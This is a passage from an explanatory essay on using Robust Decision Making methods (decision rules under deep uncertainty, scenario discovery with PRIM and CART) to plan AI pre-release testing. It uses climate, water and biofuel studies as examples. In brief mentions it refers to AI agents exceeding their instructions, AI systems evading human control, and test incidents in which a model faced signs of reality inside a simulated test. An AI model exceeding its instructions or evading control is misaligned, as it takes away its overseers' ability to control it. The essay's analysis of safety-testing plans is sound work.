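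The example is simple enough that the shares can also be calculated exactly. The possible values of a and b form a square with sides of 100. The even plan fails when a + b exceeds 120, which is a triangle in one corner with two sides of 80, or 32 per cent of the square. The 6-and-2 plan fails when b exceeds 60 − a/4, which covers 52.5 per cent. With more factors and a more complicated model, an analyst can only estimate such shares from a sample.

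Torres Lahoz and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for sample size. With k factors, the kth root of the number of runs should be at least 1.5 to 3. This root is the number of values per factor in a full grid with the same number of runs. For ten factors, the minimum is anywhere from 58 to 59,049 runs, so the rule leaves a lot to judgment.

### Listing the combinations

An analyst can describe a numerical factor with a range, but many uncertainties about AI are categorical, such as whether a company or a government develops the most powerful system. For these, the analyst can use morphological analysis, which means listing the possible states of each factor, forming every combination, and removing the ones that can't occur.

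Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, did this for the future of advanced AI. They chose 14 factors, including how suddenly capabilities improve, who develops the most advanced systems, and whether countries cooperate or race. Each factor has three or four states, and choosing one state for each gives 15,116,544 combinations. (They count 47 states in all, though their own multiplication uses 46.)

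Analysts can't check 15 million futures one by one, so they check which pairs of states are compatible. For example, if they decide that a slow takeoff can't occur with advanced AI arriving within 20 years, they remove a twelfth of all the combinations, or about 1.26 million futures, because the study has four states for takeoff and three for the timeline. A few dozen such decisions can shrink the list enormously.

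Kilian and colleagues then asked experts to score each state for impact and likelihood, though an RDM analyst would leave likelihood until later. The experts returned 42 sets of answers on impact and 79 on likelihood. Kilian and colleagues averaged the scores for each pair of states and used a clustering algorithm to sort the 1,120 pairs they kept. They wrote four futures from the clusters, ranging from "Balancing Act", in which nations turn inward and progress is slow, to "Emergence", in which AI leaps ahead during an arms race.

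The averaging is questionable. The experts' likelihood scores were 0.51 for artificial general intelligence and 0.55 for a competitive takeoff, which average to 0.53 for the pair. If these scores are probabilities, the pair can't be more likely than the less likely of the two, so its probability is at most 0.51. Four broad stories about world politics are also too coarse for comparing testing plans, although they may suit the study's own purpose of mapping the range of plausible futures.

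The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on a smaller scale. It described the future with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. That gives 512 combinations. Its staff discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures. They acknowledge that people judge plausibility differently. They also left out futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they found these less relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of futures manageable, though they didn't think them unlikely.

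Removing an implausible future requires a judgment about probability at a stage when RDM's users say they are avoiding such judgments. Removing an impossible one is easier to defend but still needs care. A team preparing for threat B might describe each test by whether the machine has an internet connection, whether the testers have told the model that it has one, and whether the model can finish the task within the rules, which gives eight combinations. Anthropic's incidents belong in one of the two combinations where the connection is open but the testers have told the model that it is closed. An analyst might remove both as impossible, assuming that testers know how they have set up their own tests.

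### Whether sampling smuggles in probabilities

The shares of failing futures look much like probabilities. If a and b were independent, and every value from 0 to 100 were equally likely, the even plan would have a 32 per cent chance of failing. A critic can therefore say that probabilities were built into the sample from the start and that the analyst has declined to defend them.

RDM has relied on scenario neutrality. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the idea that the way an analyst generates the futures should not affect how robust a plan is, provided the futures are spread evenly over a large enough range. The paper notes that several authors have shown this may not hold.

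It doesn't hold in the two-threat example. Suppose a colleague thinks that harm above 60 is far-fetched and cuts both ranges to 0 to 60. With the same threats and plans, the even plan now never fails, and the 6-and-2 plan fails in only 12.5 per cent of futures. A team that had agreed to accept any plan that fails in less than 20 per cent of futures would reject both plans on the wide ranges and accept both on the narrow ones.

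| Range of a | Range of b | Even plan fails | 6-and-2 plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 32% | 52.5% |
| 0 to 240 | 0 to 240 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0 to 100 | 0 to 40 | 5% | 1.25% |

Raising the upper limit above 60 would not make the range neutral, since a wider range also affects how the plans compare. With a limit of 240, the two plans fail in exactly the same share of futures, because most of the added futures are so harmful that both plans fail. Nobody can say what limit would be high enough, since harm from AI has no natural upper limit short of extinction.

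The Latin hypercube above also includes the assumption that a and b vary independently. A more capable model might well be both more useful to criminals and more dangerous as an agent, so the weights would tend to rise together. The even plan would fail in 40 per cent of futures if the weights were always equal, and in none if one always fell as the other rose, so that they added up to 100.

Quinn and colleagues (2020) found effects like these in a real river basin. They modelled how drought could affect hundreds of water-rights holders in the Upper Colorado, using four different designs for the futures. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, some designs drew on climate projections or reconstructions of the distant past, while others centred on the past century's records. The results differed starkly in how shortages fell among the users and in which factors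 planners should monitor. The second difference seems more troubling for testers, because a team that picks its signposts from one set of futures may watch for the wrong signs. Reed, who co-wrote the study, concludes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems. Reis and Shortridge also observe, in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes* (2020), that analysts must choose bounds and distributions even where they can't represent the uncertainty with probabilities.

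So the objection is right about the percentages. It has less force against some of the other things that an analyst can learn from the runs. The even plan fails when a + b exceeds 120, and that line stays where it is whichever futures the analyst samples. The colleague who considers harm above 60 far-fetched can agree with everyone else about the line, and then argue about which side of it the real world is on. (Scenario discovery is a way of finding such lines when the model is too complicated for algebra, although its results depend partly on the sample too.)

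The order of the plans may also change less than the percentages do. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested this on a standard hypothetical problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. They compared 4,611 pollution plans over many sets of futures. Some sets covered the possibilities evenly, some clustered around four distinct points, and some ran from the best conditions to the worst. The choice of set often changed a plan's robustness score by more than 10 per cent, but under most scoring methods, the order of the plans stayed nearly the same. Similarly, in the two-threat example, the even plan never does worse than the 6-and-2 plan, whatever the upper limit, as long as both ranges change together.

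Changing just one range can reverse the ranking of the plans. If b can't exceed 40, the 6-and-2 plan fails in 1.25 per cent of futures and the even plan in 5 per cent. A tester who already wants to concentrate on criminals could get that result by setting a low ceiling on the harm from agents, which would look like a technical detail. Similarly, McPhail and colleagues cite an airport planning experiment in which a fixed plan did better over a narrow range of future demand and an adaptive plan over a wide one. They warn that their own figures probably apply only to the lake.

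The best reply to the objection is probably to vary the sample on purpose. Reed argues that analysts who explore many futures should explore ways of generating them just as widely, and Quinn and colleagues advise planners to consider several competing hypotheses. A testing team could let people who disagree set the ranges, then look for the point where the plans' ranking changes. If a ranges from 0 to 100, the two plans tie when b's upper limit is 50. At a higher limit the even plan fails less often, and at a slightly lower one the 6-and-2 plan does. The team then has to decide whether threat B could plausibly do more than 50 units of harm. That is still a judgment about plausibility, but one upper limit is easier to argue about than a full set of probabilities, and everyone can see how the choice of plan depends on it.

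### Threats the model leaves out

Varying the sample only helps with factors in the model. Suppose the team has overlooked a threat C, with a harm weight that runs from 0 to 100 like the others. The even plan would then fail in about 93 per cent of futures, but the team would still report a failure rate of 32 per cent, however many combinations of a and b it ran.

This happened to Anthropic in a small way when it did not anticipate the 2026 incidents in its pre-release tests. Anthropic says it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the exercise's scope. It has since added tests for this but thinks other gaps probably remain.

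People sometimes think of a threat and leave it out anyway. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers in 1940 trying to identify events that could lead to war. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea without considering it. Dewar accepts that planners can't identify every way a plan could fail. As a partial remedy, he suggests showing newcomers the list of assumptions and telling them that these are all the planners could think of, because a fresh reader will often add something that seems obvious.

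Ranking threats by expected harm or by worst outcome would also miss threat C, so missing it is no reason to go back to either rule. But thousands of runs can make an analysis look more complete than a short list of threats, even when both cover the same threats. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Önkal and Aven, 2025) argues that a risk assessment should go beyond probability and lead people to expect surprises.

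For testers, expecting surprises could mean keeping some time for open-ended work, in which they look at what the AI model does without a particular threat in mind. The two-threat model is a poor guide to how much time to keep, because it includes the reduction in testing for A and B but leaves out the threats that open-ended work might uncover. If the team holds back 2 of its 8 units and splits the rest evenly, and testing keeps reducing harm at the same rate, the share of futures in which the plan fails doubles from 32 to 64 per cent. The team has to decide on the size of the reserve separately, then use the two-threat model to divide what is left.

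## Comparing testing plans without agreed probabilities

Once a team has run its testing plans through a set of futures, it has a table with a row for each plan and a column for each future. One plan is rarely best in every column, so the team needs a rule for choosing among them. If everyone agreed on probabilities, the team could weight each column by its probability and compare the plans' totals. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that don't require agreed probabilities.

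Suppose a team has three plans. Plan P concentrates on the threat that matters most in futures 1 and 2, plan Q concentrates on the threat that matters most in future 4, and plan R spreads the effort. The table gives the harm that remains after release. As in the two-threat example, a plan fails in a future if it leaves more than 30. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
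|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 35 | 75 |
| Q | 45 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| R | 28 | 28 | 28 | 70 |

### Five rules, three winners

Wald's rule, which picks the plan with the least bad worst result, chooses Q, because Q never leaves more than 50.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing plans by regret instead. A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future. In future 1, R leaves 28 and the best plan, P, leaves 5, so R's regret is 23. Savage's rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is R, whose largest regret is 23, compared with 25 for P (in future 4) and 40 for Q (in futures 1 and 2).

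Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each plan's best and worst results. The weight on the best result, α, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more optimistic the team is. At 0, the rule is the same as Wald's. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced it in 1951 for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. In this example, the rule picks Q if α is below about 0.38 and P if α is higher. It never picks R, whose best result is much worse than P's and whose worst result is much worse than Q's.

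Laplace's rule gives every future the same weight because the team has no reason to think one more likely than another. P has the lowest average, at 30.

The domain criterion, as Starr first proposed it in the 1960s, favours the plan that is best in the most futures. Here that is P, which is best in two. RDM analysts usually count the futures in which a plan meets a set standard. If the standard is the limit of 30, R meets it in three futures, P in two and Q in none.

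In the formulas below, h₁ to hₙ are the harms a plan leaves in the n futures, and b₁ to bₙ are the lowest harms any plan leaves in each future. The plan with the lowest score ranks first, except under the domain criterion, where the plan with the highest score does.

| Rule | Score for a plan | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | max(h₁, …, hₙ) | 75 | 50 | 70 | Q |
| Savage | max(h₁ − b₁, …, hₙ − bₙ) | 25 | 40 | 23 | R |
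| Hurwicz, with α = 0.5 | α × min(h₁, …, hₙ) + (1 − α) × max(h₁, …, hₙ) | 40 | 47.5 | 49 | P |
| Laplace | (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n | 30 | 46.25 | 38.5 | P |
| Domain criterion | share of futures with h ≤ 30 | 2/4 | 0/4 | 3/4 | R |

Each plan ranks first under at least one rule, so choosing a rule is a value judgement. A team that uses Wald's rule and picks Q over P accepts 40 more units of harm in each of the first two futures to avoid 25 in the fourth. Under Laplace's rule, a unit of harm counts the same in every future. Under the domain criterion, 31 units of harm are no better than 75, since both exceed the limit.

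The limit is a value judgement too. R wins only if the limit is at least 28 and below 35. If the team lowered it from 30 to 25, P would win, because R would no longer pass in any future. If the team raised it to 50, Q would pass in all four futures and win.

### Why RDM usually counts futures

The domain criterion comes closest to RDM's aim of finding plans that do well across many futures. It also prevents a single extreme future from deciding the result, which can happen under Wald's and Savage's rules. Analysts sometimes use Savage's rule too. They don't regard any rule as best in all circumstances, and they often choose one with the decision makers while framing the problem.

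Analysts can also count the futures in which each plan's regret is small and look for the plan with the highest count. This is useful when outcomes vary enormously across futures, because every plan may meet a fixed limit in the mild futures and miss it in the severe ones. The plans may still differ in regret in both groups.

But someone has to decide how much regret counts as small. If the team accepts regret of up to 10, P qualifies in three futures and Q and R in one each, so P wins. If it accepts up to 24, R qualifies in all four and wins. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of RDM, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) found no guidance from RDM's developers on where to set this threshold, and they presume that decision makers have to set it themselves.

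### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

An early RDM study of climate policy (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) shows how a regret comparison works on a real problem. Economists broadly agree that a good climate policy puts a price on carbon, but they agree less about whether governments should also subsidise low-emission technologies, since subsidies have a mixed record. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy, both together, and neither.

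In one simulation, many producers choose among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers don't know exactly how a new technology will perform, and they learn from their own experience and from others who have tried it. A promising technology can therefore stay unpopular because too few people have used it, which can also keep its price high. A subsidy might help in that case, but it would mostly waste money if producers would adopt good technologies without it.

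The strategies could change over time. The tax rose at a fixed rate, but no faster than the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, and returned to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended once the technology reached a large enough market share, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years.

The model had 30 uncertain inputs, including the future cost of each technology, how fast producers learn from one another, and how much damage climate change does. Robalino and Lempert took plausible ranges for the inputs from the economic literature. They also required every future to reproduce economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and didn't let technologies spread faster than the fastest historical cases. A search algorithm looking for the most varied set of futures that met these conditions found 1,611. Although all of them matched the same historical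 record, their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

Robalino and Lempert ran every strategy in every future and measured regret by the present value of world economic output. The tax and the combination consistently beat the other two strategies. To compare those two, they plotted the five most important inputs in pairs, which gave ten charts. On every chart, the combination had lower and less variable regret than the tax, except in the corner where producers adopted new technologies easily, climate damage was low, or both.

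The combination's regret was also fairly small in the futures where the tax alone did better, while the tax's regret was fairly large in the futures where the combination did better. Someone who can't tell which kind of future is coming therefore risks less by choosing the combination. Comparing regret seems to measure what people usually want from a robust plan better than counting wins would.

Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only at this point. They mapped which strategy does better for each pair of probabilities, one for high climate damage and one for an economy in which new technologies spread with difficulty. Mogensen and Thorstad summarise the result as showing that the combination is preferable when both probabilities are moderate or large. A sceptic about subsidies can find their own beliefs on the map and see whether the conclusion still holds.

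The charts covered only a handful of the 30 inputs, so Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm to vary the others and look for futures that contradicted their conclusion. The algorithm ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper without finding any.

A testing team could copy most of these steps, but not the requirement that every future reproduce fifty years of data. That requirement excluded many futures without anyone having to judge how likely they were. Cybercrime records might similarly help rule out some scenarios for attacks that use AI, but no comparable record exists for AI systems that evade human control or help someone make a new pathogen.

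### How often the rules disagree

Robalino and Lempert didn't have to defend their choice of rule, because the combination came out ahead under both the domain criterion and Savage's rule. The invented table of testing plans, by contrast, was built to make the rules disagree. In practice, whether the rules agree seems to depend mostly on how bad the worst futures are.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues compared ten rules on three water problems in *Robustness Metrics* (2018). The first was Adelaide's water supply, with 72 plans and 125 futures. The second was the operation of Lake Como in Italy, with 19 plans and 28 futures, judged separately on flooding and irrigation. The third was flood protection on the Waas, an invented river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 futures. For every pair of plans, they checked whether two rules ranked the plans in the same order. Two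 rules that ranked plans at random would agree about half the time.

| Rules compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and Savage | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Laplace and Hurwicz | 90% | 95% | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Savage and Hurwicz | 93% | 98% | 89% | 100% | 87% |
| Wald and Laplace | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
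| Wald and Savage | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Wald and Hurwicz | 51% | 100% | 84% | 98% | 98% |

The classic rules agreed on most pairs, except that Wald's rule disagreed with the others in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, meaning that supply did not meet demand in any year. Wald's rule uses only the worst future, so it ranked all of those plans as equal. Ranking AI threats by their worst outcome similarly leaves most of them tied. A set of AI futures that includes a few extreme catastrophes would probably resemble Adelaide more than the Waas.

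High agreement between two rules does not guarantee that they choose the same plan. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so two rules that agree on 95 per cent of the pairs still disagree on about 128, which may include pairs containing the winning plan. The comparison also leaves out the domain criterion, the rule that RDM uses most.

McPhail and colleagues trace the disagreements to three steps in calculating a score. A rule may use the outcome itself, the regret, or only whether the plan passed. It may use every future or just the extreme ones. It then combines the results into one number, and this step had the most influence. Rules based on the shape of a plan's results, rather than their level, often ranked plans in nearly the reverse order. In Adelaide, a rule that scores the peakedness of the results agreed with Laplace's rule on only 9 per cent of pairs.

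Other studies differ on how much the choice of rule matters. Giuliani and Castelletti, whose Lake Como plans McPhail and colleagues later reused, applied the classic rules to the lake and found that an analyst who picks a rule that doesn't match the decision maker's attitude to risk can underestimate how well the system will perform. Herman and colleagues found in 2015 that the rule could significantly affect which water plan won, although two rules based on regret tended to agree. But Lempert and Collins got similar results in 2007 from expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret-based robust rule.

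Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, note that analysts have little guidance on which measure to choose. McPhail and colleagues recommend counting the futures in which a plan succeeds if it has to meet a hard requirement, such as keeping a city from running out of water. If the worry is overspending on something unnecessary, they recommend regret. They also recommend giving severe futures more weight when the consequences of failure are worse. This advice is sensible, but a testing team has all three concerns at once, because it may have to meet a safety standard, it can't waste a week, and some of the failures would be catastrophic.

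The simplest response is to calculate all five scores, which takes almost no extra effort once the runs are done. If the same plan scores best under every rule, the team doesn't need to argue about which rule to use. If different rules favor different plans, as with P, Q and R, the team can at least see that the argument is about how much to give up in ordinary futures for protection in future 4.

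### A norm of rationality or a useful shortcut

Robust satisficing means choosing the plan that meets a set standard in the widest range of futures. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) argue in *What Makes A Good Decision?* that when probabilities are unknown or imprecise, trying to maximise expected utility may be self-deceptive. They say a rational person should instead decide what outcome would be good enough and choose the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. They see robust satisficing as the standard of rationality for such decisions, not a compromise for people who lack the time to do better. Ben-Haim also developed info-gap theory.

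RDM's developers don't usually claim that the method shows how people ought to choose. Lempert describes it as an aid to framing problems, and he objected to the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad that RDM studies often compare several decision rules. They reply that he has also called robustness and satisficing "particularly appropriate" under deep uncertainty, which is a claim about how people ought to choose.

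If robust satisficing is only a shortcut, its advocates should be able to show that people who use it get better results. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that advocates can't show this for long-term policy, because the results won't be known for decades. Testers are in a slightly better position, because they can often see within a year or so of a release whether a threat they skipped led to ordinary incidents. But they most need a rule for catastrophes, and they can't learn much about those this way because catastrophes are rare or have never happened.

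The argument for treating it as a norm starts from the risk that a plan that is optimal under one probability estimate may be disastrous under another that the evidence doesn't exclude. If a team skips the pandemic test because its best guess is 1 in a million, and the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is a hundred times what the team assumed. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence often fails to settle the probabilities but still advises people to estimate them as best they can and maximise expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad find it intuitively unwise to rely so heavily on one guess. They think Wald's and Hurwicz's rules have a similar problem, because those rules depend only on one or two extreme possibilities.

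### Whether a Bayesian would do as well

A Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to everything and maximises expected value, can reasonably reply that counting futures gives each one equal weight, as Laplace's rule does. Suppose the Bayesian assigns equal probabilities to the four futures and scores a plan 1 wherever it passes and 0 wherever it fails. The expected scores are 0.5 for P, 0 for Q and 0.75 for R. These are the same as the domain criterion's scores, and the Bayesian chooses R. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta pointed out this equivalence for their own robustness measure in 1972, in one of the founding papers on robustness.

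The equivalence also creates a problem for the Bayesian, who has to justify the equal probabilities. Suppose the analyst had split future 4 into four slightly different versions with the same results. Laplace's rule would now pick Q, with an average of 47.9 compared with 49.3 for P, although nobody has learned anything new about the threats. A spread-out set of probabilities depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities, and the domain criterion has the same weakness.

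A defender of robust satisficing could count probability estimates instead of weighting futures. The team would gather all the estimates that the evidence allows and choose the plan whose expected harm is acceptable under the largest share of them. This version also faces an objection from Savage. Someone who gives each of the two pandemic experts a 50% chance of being right is committed to the average of their estimates, so an ordinary probability replaces the deep uncertainty.

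Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that Savage's objection depends on exactly one of the estimates being correct. The evidence may instead support no precise probability, in which case the right response may be to hold the whole range of estimates. The share of estimates under which a plan does well would then not be a probability. They aren't sure this reply will persuade people, partly because RDM's own literature often describes the probabilities as unknown, as though a correct one existed. The reply also doesn't help with the more common practice of counting futures, because exactly one future will come true. They think it is harder to deny that this practice implicitly relies on probabilities.

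The two ways of counting can lead a team to choose different plans. If the team gives equal weight to every possible way of dividing probability among the four futures, P's expected harm is 30 or less under about 54 per cent of them. R's is 30 or less under only about 14 per cent, because R meets that limit only if the probability of future 4 is below about 1 in 21. The team would therefore choose R if it counted futures, but P if it counted these divisions of probability, which is easier to defend.

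The Bayesian seems right that robust satisficing doesn't avoid probabilities, at least as RDM usually applies it. This weakens the claim that robust satisficing is a separate standard of rationality. It matters less for RDM as a procedure, because a Bayesian would also want to know in which futures a plan fails and how much the choice depends on the starting probabilities.

### Good enough or best

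The dispute also concerns why a plan need only be good enough. A team could count the futures in which each plan is the best available, as Starr originally proposed. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which each voter names one favourite. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy and 40 per cent prefer the tax alone, so the mix wins. If the ballot instead offers two versions of the mix and its supporters divide evenly between them, each version gets 30 per cent and the tax wins. Counting the futures in which a plan is good enough is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so splitting a plan into versions doesn't hurt it.

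This matters for testers because the list of plans is fairly arbitrary. A team can describe one plan as a single option or as a dozen slightly different timetables, and its choice between plans that really differ shouldn't depend on which description it uses.

Regret has a similar problem, since it depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds a plan S that leaves 0, 60, 60 and 90. S is now the best plan in future 1, so R's regret there rises from 23 to 28. P's largest regret is still 25, so Savage's rule switches from R to P, and S finishes last. A count with a fixed limit of 30 still picks R. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret thresholds that RDM usually uses and recommend a fixed one. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if no policy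 could have prevented it and every policy therefore had zero regret.

Their case for fixed limits is strong, but it has a drawback that they don't dwell on. All three testing plans exceed 30 in future 4, so a fixed limit treats them as equally bad there, even though Q would leave 20 units less harm than R. Such a difference may matter most in the worst futures. A fixed limit also can't distinguish R from a plan that leaves 10, 10, 10 and 70, which is at least as good in every future and much better in three. To address this second problem, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition and using other grounds, such as ruling out plans that are worse across the board, to choose among those that pass it equally well.

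They also concede that a voting method that doesn't need a threshold might suit the purpose better than approval voting. They consider this the biggest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing for long-term decisions.

A team that worries about future 4 could add a second limit, such as 60 units of harm, that no plan may exceed in any future. Only Q would pass, so the team would again be choosing by the worst case and accepting 45 units of harm in each of the three milder futures. The team would do better to look for a fourth plan that does about as well as R in futures 1 to 3 but leaves less harm in future 4.

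## Finding the conditions under which a plan fails, and revising the plan

Before a team can design a better plan, it has to know what the failures of the current one have in common. With only four futures, the team can easily see that plan R fails in the fourth, but nobody can find the pattern by reading a table of a thousand futures and a dozen uncertain factors. Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to find a short description of the conditions under which a plan fails.

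In scenario discovery, analysts start from the consequences and work back to the conditions that produce them, whereas in ordinary scenario planning people write a few futures before working out the consequences. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, treats a scenario as a vulnerability of a particular plan, meaning a set of conditions in which that plan performs poorly. Two testing plans can therefore have quite different scenarios even if the analyst ran both through the same futures.

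### Peeling away the successes

The analyst first labels every run as a pass or a failure, usually by checking whether one result crosses a limit, such as 30 units of remaining harm. The most common algorithm for then finding the conditions under which the plan fails is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

PRIM begins with a box that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice, typically 5 or 10 per cent of the futures in the box, from each end of each factor's range. In the simplest version, it makes the cut that most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures, then repeats this on the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because the slices are so thin that one poor cut removes few futures. When the box reaches a minimum size or stops improving, the algorithm tries adding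 small slices back, in case it cut too much.

The even plan from the two-threat example fails when the harm weights for cyberattacks (a) and for agents that exceed their instructions (b) add up to more than 120, which happens in 32 per cent of futures. If each cut removes 10 per cent of the remaining futures, PRIM can start with the lowest or highest values of a or b. Cutting the lowest values of a raises the share of failures to about 36 per cent, because the plan never fails when a is below 10 (b would have to exceed 110). Cutting the highest values of a would lower the share to about 27 per cent. PRIM might therefore cut the lowest values of a and then the lowest values of b, which brings the share to about 40 per cent. It then continues towards the corner where both weights are high.

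Analysts judge the resulting box by its coverage and density:

- coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures
- density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box

Coverage is low if the box misses many failures, and density is low if the box contains many futures in which the plan works. For the even plan, the two measures can be calculated exactly:

| Box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
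| Both weights above 20 | 50% | 100% |
| Both weights above 40 | 78% | 87.5% |
| Both weights above 50 | 92% | 72% |
| Both weights above 60 | 100% | 50% |

The smallest box contains nothing but failures, yet it could mislead a team into thinking that the plan fails only when both threats are severe. The plan also fails when a is 100 and b is 30, because it leaves 32.5 units of harm.

The third measure is interpretability, meaning how easily people can understand and use the description. Nobody has a good formula for it. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) lists some proxies, such as the number of boxes and the number of factors each box restricts. It also cites advice to use no more than three or four boxes, each restricting two or three factors. Improving one of the three measures usually worsens another, so PRIM gives the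 analyst the whole sequence of boxes to choose from.

### The biofuel data

The standard worked example comes from a 2010 article by Bryant and Lempert about a proposed requirement for renewable energy in the United States. Of 882 runs of a model with nine uncertain factors, they marked 89 as cases of interest because the policy was especially expensive in them. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a free software package, works through the same data.

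PRIM's last box held 45 runs, all of them cases, but it covered only 51 per cent of all cases and restricted six of the nine factors, which is a lot for a policymaker to keep in mind. So the analyst picked an earlier box in the sequence, which held 87 runs, 67 of them cases, and restricted only four factors.

Some of those four limits might have arisen by chance from the particular runs sampled. To check, the analyst repeated the search on ten random subsets of the runs and counted how often each factor appeared in a comparable box. The total supply of biomass, the price of extra biomass once that supply runs out, and the responsiveness of demand to price appeared all ten times. The cost of making fuel from cellulose appeared nine times, and no other factor appeared more than twice.

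Another check estimates the probability that an irrelevant factor would, by chance, improve the box as much as the factor being tested. This probability was about 16 per cent for the cost of cellulosic fuel and practically zero for the other three factors. The tutorial therefore drops the cost limit, although it had passed the first check nine times out of ten. Dropping it added eight runs to the box, only one of which was a case.

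The final box limits three factors and contains 95 runs. Of these, 68 are cases, a density of 72 per cent, and they make up 76 per cent of all cases, which is the box's coverage. The policy tends to be expensive when the supply of biomass is low to moderate, extra biomass costs a lot, and buyers hardly cut back when prices rise. Only 10 per cent of all runs were cases, so a run in the box is about seven times as likely to be a case as a run drawn at random from the full set.

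### The failures outside the box

That left 21 cases among the other 787 runs. The algorithm searched for a second box and rejected the best one it found because its score of 0.35 was below the tutorial's minimum of 0.8.

The tutorial calls this score coverage, but the exact figure in the output, 0.35416…, does not correspond to a whole number of the 21 cases. It matches 17 cases out of 48 runs, so it is almost certainly a density. If so, 17 of the 21 unexplained cases did lie close together, but among 31 runs in which the policy was affordable. Keeping the second box would have raised the combined coverage to 96 per cent and lowered the density to 59 per cent. A policymaker might reasonably reject that trade-off, while a team more worried about missing a catastrophe than about a false alarm might accept it.

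Explaining three-quarters of the failures is a good result for an energy policy, but whether it is good for AI testers depends on how severe the remaining failures are. Coverage counts all failures equally, so it would still be 76 per cent if the three deadliest runs were among the 21 failures outside the box.

PRIM is also likely to miss rare catastrophes because of its minimum box size. Ter Horst and colleagues set the minimum at 5 per cent of the runs, and the smallest box in the biofuel search was about that size. Suppose that 9 of the 882 runs had ended in catastrophe, all for the same reason. If the analyst was looking only for catastrophes, a box of 45 runs that contained all nine would have a density of only 20 per cent. Running more futures wouldn't help on its own, because if 1 per cent of them still ended in catastrophe, those could fill at most a fifth of a box that held 5 per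 cent of the runs.

A team can partly get around this by labelling catastrophes separately from ordinary failures and repeating the search for catastrophes alone, with many more runs and a much smaller minimum box size. With 100,000 runs, even a box containing 0.5 per cent of them would hold 500, enough to tell a pattern from a coincidence. The team can also read the leftover failures one by one, which is feasible when there are 21.

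### Decision trees

The main alternative to PRIM is Classification and Regression Trees (CART). It divides the futures into two groups with a yes-or-no question about one factor, such as whether the price of extra biomass is above 148. It then divides each group in the same way. At each step, it chooses the question that best separates cases from the rest. Each final branch is a box. CART runs without an analyst's help, but it tends to produce many boxes.

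On the biofuel data, CART produced eight boxes. The best one contained 84 runs, 54 of which were cases of interest, and had 61 per cent coverage and 64 per cent density. It restricts only two factors, but it is worse than PRIM's final box on both measures. Adding CART's next-best box raises coverage to 83 per cent but lowers density to 57 per cent.

The two algorithms also selected different factors. CART never used the supply of biomass, which had turned up in all ten of PRIM's repeated searches, but it used the yield of cellulosic fuel, which had turned up in only two. Both descriptions fit the data fairly well, but a planner who relied on CART's wouldn't know to monitor the supply of biomass. It seems worth running both algorithms for an important decision.

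Ter Horst and colleagues compared the algorithms on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They drew 10,000 points, marked those inside a tilted rectangle or a tilted barbell as cases, and blurred the edges because real models rarely produce sharp ones. They also tested HHCART(D), a version of CART that can split the data diagonally.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
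|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

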